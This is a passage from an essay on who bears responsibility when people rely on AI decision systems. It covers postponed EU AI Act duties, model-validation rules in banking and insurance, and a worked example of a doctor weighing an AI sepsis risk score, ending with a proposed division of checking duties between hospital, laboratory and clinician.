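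None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review notes that these products include medical devices. A system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The amendment also weakened a duty on deployers of every AI system, who once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now only have to take measures to support their learning.

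One reason for the delay was a lack of agreed technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Someone denied a loan because of an automated score can already demand an explanation, but Article 26 won't require her bank to supervise the system for another year.

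Banks and insurers are also subject to older rules, which Article 26 partly accepts in place of its own. A bank that complies with financial law on internal governance counts as having met the duty to monitor. The EU's Solvency II directive of 2009 lets insurers use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, if those models meet standards of statistical quality, validation and documentation. Models bought from other companies must meet the same standards. American bank regulators, in guidance issued in 2011, similarly expected a bank to test a bought-in model against the bank's own results and to obtain the seller's evidence that it worked, even when the seller kept the details secret.

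These rules require of a firm roughly what the argument's second premise requires of a user. The firm must employ people who can validate the model, and it must give loan officers a figure that those people are prepared to defend. Each loan officer does not have to validate the model personally.

### A doctor with four minutes

The difference between a person and an institution matters most when time is short. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in cancer care, says that doctors have to accept, question or override an AI's recommendations, often under time pressure and with incomplete information. An emergency doctor may have even less time.

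Suppose a clinician has four minutes to decide whether to treat a feverish patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI system estimates the probability of sepsis at 0.06. Suppose also that untreated sepsis does 10 units of harm on average, and that treatment prevents all of it but does 1 unit of harm itself, whether or not the patient has sepsis. Treatment then reduces expected harm only if the probability of sepsis is above 0.1, and the system's estimate is below that threshold.

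She notices that the patient's skin is mottled. Suppose that, among patients with this score, mottled skin is three times as common in those with sepsis as in those without. If the system did not use the skin finding, she should multiply the odds of 6 to 94 by three, which gives a risk of about 0.16, and treat the patient. If the 0.06 already reflects mottling entered by a nurse, she should keep that estimate and not treat. The right decision depends on the system's inputs, which she can't find out in four minutes. The hospital could have found out before it bought the system, and shown the inputs beside the score.

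Suppose she accepts the 0.06, knowing of no reason to doubt it, and the patient dies of sepsis. Her decision contributed to the death, and she owes the family and the hospital an account of it. But a low score doesn't rule out sepsis, so she isn't to blame if she examined the patient properly and the hospital had good evidence for the score. She would be to blame if she had thought the score was wrong but followed it to avoid an argument. The hospital might share that blame, for instance if it required doctors to get a senior colleague's signature to override the system but not to follow it.

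There may also have been a fault that no doctor could see. İlgen and colleagues warn that when hospitals connect their data systems, a mismatch of units can pass every automatic check and lead to a confident result with no sign of the problem. For example, the risk score might use lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood during sepsis. If the laboratory starts to report it in different units, a dangerous 4 millimoles per litre could reach the system as 4 milligrams per decilitre, which is about a ninth as much and looks harmless. The doctor would then see a reassuring score. It would be absurd to blame her for this, though people easily could because her name is on the decision.

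She can't prevent such errors by checking every score herself. If she sees thirty patients in a ten-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes, she would spend half the shift on checks. A duty that she could fulfil only by neglecting her patients isn't one that anyone should give her. The work divides more sensibly like this:

| Task | Who can do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what information the score uses, and show it to doctors | The hospital, with the developer's help | Before anyone uses the system |
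| Compare scores with what happened to the hospital's own patients | The hospital | Before use, and after every update |
| Test the connection after the laboratory changes anything | The laboratory and the hospital's technical staff | The same day |
| Examine the patient, and notice what the score leaves out | The doctor | At the bedside |
| Note the score, the decision and a short reason | The doctor, on a form that takes seconds | At the time, or straight afterwards |

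The hospital may have trouble meeting its share of the responsibility. İlgen and colleagues point out that when a company keeps its model secret, a hospital may be unable to verify the basis for a recommendation or tell whether the model has changed since the last evaluation. The hospital can partly get around this without the company's help if the system lets it enter test cases. It can run the same thousand old cases every month, and a shift in the scores will reveal most changes that matter. It can also refuse to buy a system whose developer won't announce updates. By Martin's principle, the developer is responsible for what the hospital still can't discover.

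A small organisation, such as a town with one official and one barrier, can't employ a statistician to validate a flood model, so the forecasting centre or a national agency would have to do it for many towns at once and publish the results for each quay. Until then, the official may still be right to use the model, because ignoring it could do the town more harm. But she should tell the council that nobody has tested it at their quay, because the council, unlike her, can pay for a test.
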